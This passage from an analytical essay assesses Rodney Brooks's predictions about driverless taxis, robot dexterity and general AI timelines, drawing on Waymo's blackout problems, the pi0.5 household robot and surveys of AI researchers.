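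The stopped cars also blocked one another. An analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that this is a problem for any system that helps each car separately, since one car may have to move before another can. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked Waymo to get its cars off the road after hearing that they were blocking emergency vehicles. Waymo's representative later admitted to "a small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The company's filing mentions two cars that emergency workers moved by hand, but the number that got in their way may be different.

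Thousands of successful crossings are evidence against Brooks's first guess about the green lights. His other criticism is stronger. He thinks Waymo kept a check from its early testing without enough people to support it. Waymo more or less agrees, saying it introduced the check out of caution when the service was small. Missy Cummings of George Mason University concluded in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that governments need to regulate how companies use remote help.

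The episode also illustrates what Brooks means by competence. A person who drives past several dark junctions and shop windows concludes that the power is out, and is not puzzled by the next dark junction. Waymo's engineers had to supply this conclusion afterwards. The company can now mark an area as having a blackout, so that its cars send fewer requests there, and an alarm goes off when requests suddenly increase. This should work well in the next power cut but will help much less in an earthquake or flood. Engineers can make a very safe taxi by fixing one kind of failure after another, but a general system would have to fix more of its failures itself.

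### Robots in unfamiliar homes

Unlike a self-driving car, which avoids contact, a household robot has to touch things all day. Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that companies are training robot hands on the wrong data. They mostly use video of people's hands or recordings of people operating robots, which show how a hand moves but not what it feels. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors. Brooks describes an experiment in which someone with numbed fingertips took about four times as long as usual to light a match, although she could still see it clearly.

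Brooks also doubts in the essay that learning is the right approach to dexterity at all. In his January scorecard, he admits that he may be wrong about this, but he is confident that for at least the next ten years companies will be collecting the wrong data and trying to learn the wrong thing.

Vision-language-action models are the main test of this view. They extend the multimodal design to robots by taking camera pictures and a written instruction and producing movements. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described one called π0.5. It works roughly like this:

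1. An image encoder passes the camera pictures to a language model, as in other multimodal models.
2. Given an instruction such as "clean the kitchen", the model writes a small next step, such as "pick up the plate".
3. Another part of the network turns this step into about one second of movement for the robot's arms and wheels.
4. The robot moves, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

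The company trained π0.5 on about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes, and on much more data from other robots and the web. It then tested the model in homes outside the training data, where the robot put dishes in the sink and clothes in a basket. Once the number of training homes neared 100, the model did almost as well in a new home as a model trained in that home.

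This is real progress on something Brooks considers very hard, and the robot did it without a sense of touch in its grippers. But each arm ended in two parallel jaws instead of fingers, and picking up a plate with them requires much less control of force than striking a match. The company also reported that the robot had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles, and that it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer repeatedly while putting things away. Brooks points out that by the age of four, children can open doors with handles they have never seen before.

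The experiment shows that a robot can transfer skills to an unfamiliar kitchen after training mainly on pictures, words and recorded movements, which is more than Brooks's account of the data would suggest. It did not test his claim about human-like dexterity, because none of the robot's tasks required that level of dexterity.

Brooks also worries about walking robots falling on people. Doubling a robot's height while keeping its proportions makes it eight times as heavy and its centre of mass twice as high, so it releases 16 times as much energy when it falls. A robot 1.8 metres tall that weighs 80 kg would weigh 10 kg at half the height. Brooks notes that many companies are now making lighter robots, but these are too weak to help an old person out of bed, which is one of the main reasons people give for wanting humanoid robots.

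He also complains that humanoid companies show robots moving on their own in videos but have people operate them in live demonstrations. Some people in the industry share his doubts. The January scorecard quotes Kaan Dogrusoz, the head of Weave Robotics, who compared today's humanoids to Apple's Newton, a handheld computer released before the technology was ready.

### How Brooks scores himself

Most of Brooks's predictions are that something will not happen before a given year, so they are correct if it happens later or never. In his July post, he also scored several predictions before their dates because he saw no chance that events would prove him wrong by then.

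Here are the predictions that bear most on perception and general AI.

| Prediction of January 2018 | Brooks's own verdict | Difficulty for an outside grader |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities, no earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early | Waymo is growing faster than he assumed |
| A driverless taxi in one major city with free choice of pick-up and drop-off, no earlier than 2032 | Still open, though something like it came 8 years early | He accepts remote help for the 50 cities but not here |
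| General agreement on the "next big thing" beyond deep learning, 2023 to 2027 | Correct: language models in 2023 | Language models are a form of deep learning |
| A conversational agent with long-term context on sale in 2025 | Too optimistic | Some assistants now save notes between conversations |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, no earlier than 2028 | Correct, scored early | The date has not arrived |
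| An AI system with an ongoing existence at the level of a mouse, no earlier than 2030 | Open | He has not said how to test it |
| A robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048 | Open | "Seems" depends on who is watching |

Brooks's prediction about 50 cities is probably correct, but it is not as safe as he thinks. In July he expected Waymo to be in ten cities by the end of 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50. But by December it was already in about 15, up from five a year earlier. Tripling again would bring it to 45 by the end of 2027, though adding 30 cities is much harder than adding ten.

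He generously agreed to count services whose cars get remote help, which made this prediction easier to refute. But he does not apply the same rule to his prediction about free choice of pick-up and drop-off. If he did, that prediction would be wrong by about eight years, unless his other objection holds. He says that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house, whereas a human driver would.

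Brooks's prediction about deep learning matters most to whether classifiers are a path to superintelligence, and he grades it too generously. He was right that something big would appear by about 2023 and that somebody had already published the key idea. He admits that he did not foresee language models, and had thought a year earlier that the next big thing might combine neural networks with symbols. But in 2018 he predicted something "beyond deep learning", and language models are a much larger and more general use of deep learning. He describes them in the same scorecard as built on top of deep networks.

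In other cases he may be too hard on himself. He calls his prediction about conversational agents too optimistic because language models have limited memory. But his prediction was about an agent, and a program around the model can save notes and supply them to the model later. Whether this amounts to "long term context" depends on how much the agent has to remember and how well it uses the notes.

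The mouse prediction will cause the same kind of argument. Brooks wants a system for which no day repeats another, and says he would need a whole new post to explain what he means. The agents that ran vending machines kept notes for months of simulated time, so their days differed in one sense, but a mouse learns its way around a new house without notes. Unless Brooks chooses a test before 2030, people will be able to score this prediction either way.

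The form of the predictions makes it hard to compare Brooks with other forecasters. Someone who said that none of these things would ever happen would match him on every "no earlier than" date that has passed so far. A fairer comparison would use probabilities. The Brier score, a standard measure, is

$$(p - o)^2$$

where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose Brooks had given a 10% chance that driverless taxis would reach 50 cities before 2028, and an optimist had given 50%. If it doesn't happen, Brooks scores 0.01 and the optimist 0.25. If it does, Brooks scores 0.81 and the optimist still gets 0.25. Brooks gives no probabilities, so nobody can tell how much he would lose by being wrong.

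His pessimism has still been more accurate than the optimism of the time. He kept a list of 20 predictions that executives made about self-driving cars around 2017. By his count, the deadlines for 18 of them had passed by the start of 2026, and none of those 18 had come true. His definition of driving without human help is strict, but it matches what the executives had promised.

Brooks has made a new set of predictions for the decade to 2036, without specific dates. He predicts that the dexterity of robots in use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands", but adds that it may improve markedly and still be pathetic, which makes the prediction very hard to grade. He also predicts that the rate of human intervention will decide whether driverless taxis make money, which anyone could check if the companies published the rate.

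### Centuries, or nobody knows

Brooks's estimates for general AI are much longer than those for cars. MIRI took his 2014 remark about the next few hundred years to mean that general AI was centuries away, which goes slightly further than what he wrote. In the same essay he wrote that with spectacular luck there might be AI with the intentionality of a lizard within thirty years (by 2044). In 2018 he claimed that it would be more than fifty years before an AI could meet MIT's degree requirements. That year, for Martin Ford's book of interviews *Architects of Intelligence*, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2200 at 50 percent.

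The MIT claim is hard to judge because it could cover everything a student does there or only the examinations. Models now solve mathematics far beyond most undergraduate courses, but MIT also expects its students to work in laboratories and to pass a swimming test or take a swimming class. If the claim includes these physical requirements, it depends on robots, and the safe date is much later.

In 2014, Brooks supported his view by citing Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's analysis of 95 predictions of human-level AI, made from 1950 onwards. They found that experts' predictions did not differ from other people's, and that forecasters tended to put human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing in. Brooks told everyone to relax, concluding that nobody knows, that people just guess, and that most of the predictions had already turned out wrong.

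Sotala objected in a comment on the essay that if nobody knows when human-level AI will come, nobody should be confident that it will come soon or that it is a long way off. Brooks had used the forecasters' ignorance against those who said "soon" and then made a confident forecast of his own.

A small calculation shows why ignorance does not favour a late date. Suppose someone knows only that general AI will take between 10 and 1,000 years, and considers each doubling of the waiting time equally likely. The probability that it arrives within *t* years is then

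$$P(T < t) = \frac{\ln(t/10)}{\ln(1000/10)}$$

This gives about 35% for the first 50 years, 30% for the next 150, and 35% for anything later. Different limits would change these numbers, but a person this uncertain could not call either the first 50 years or the time beyond 200 years negligible.

The record of failed predictions supports some of what Brooks says. If forecasters have repeatedly said "twenty years" and been wrong, the next person who says it deserves less trust. Bostrom's explanation, which MIRI quotes, is that twenty years is near enough to attract attention but far enough to leave room for breakthroughs, and is about as long as many forecasters have left in their careers. But a reason to discount the forecasts is not evidence of when the event will happen. Some of the 95 predictions had also not come due in 2014, so nobody could yet call them wrong.

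MIRI compared the situation with flight. In 1850 an educated person could look back on a long series of failed attempts to build a heavier-than-air flying machine and reasonably doubt that one would fly within 60 years. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. MIRI argued that it would have been unreasonable in 1850 to say confidently that flight was centuries away. Not knowing how to build a flying machine didn't show that it couldn't be done, so that confidence would have required a good theory of flight.

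MIRI chose an example in which the optimists turned out to be right, and it warned readers about hindsight. It also admitted that people in 2014 might have been like someone in 1750, with a century and a half to wait. Nuclear fusion power, which physicists have been promising since the 1950s, would have suggested a different lesson. But the analogy only has to show that success can come soon after a long period of failure, and one example is enough to show that.

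Brooks could answer that he was relying on his list of missing abilities and his experience with robots, not on ignorance. That is a proper basis for a forecast, and a stronger one than the 95 predictions had. But he has misjudged some abilities he thought were far off, such as programming. He has been more reliable about robots.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys of AI researchers draw on many people's judgement instead of one person's, but the answers depend heavily on the question. A 2013 survey asked the 100 most cited authors in AI when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, if scientific progress continued without interruption. Only 29 replied. According to MIRI, their median answers were a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Bostrom thought the respondents gave too little probability to late dates.

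In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts ran a far larger survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some of them when machines without help would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2047. It asked others the same about every occupation, and their combined answers gave an even chance by 2116. The two dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks. In the survey a year earlier, the date for tasks was 2060. These researchers know a great deal about AI, but they evidently do not have stable opinions about when it will match people.

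These questions are about when general AI will come, not which methods will produce it. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked about methods in a survey for its March 2025 report. Of 475 respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that "scaling up current AI approaches" would produce general AI.

Brooks could fairly cite this in his favour. But respondents had to decide what "current approaches" included. Someone who thinks language models need a better memory could answer "unlikely", and so could someone who thinks all of deep learning is a dead end. The researchers who chose to respond may also differ from those who didn't. And the question didn't cover whether deep learning with a few more inventions would be enough.

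The AAAI result and the AI Impacts dates are compatible, because a researcher can believe both that present methods will not produce general AI and that people will find better ones by mid-century. If many researchers think this, they agree with Brooks that something important is missing, but they expect to find it about 150 years sooner than he does.
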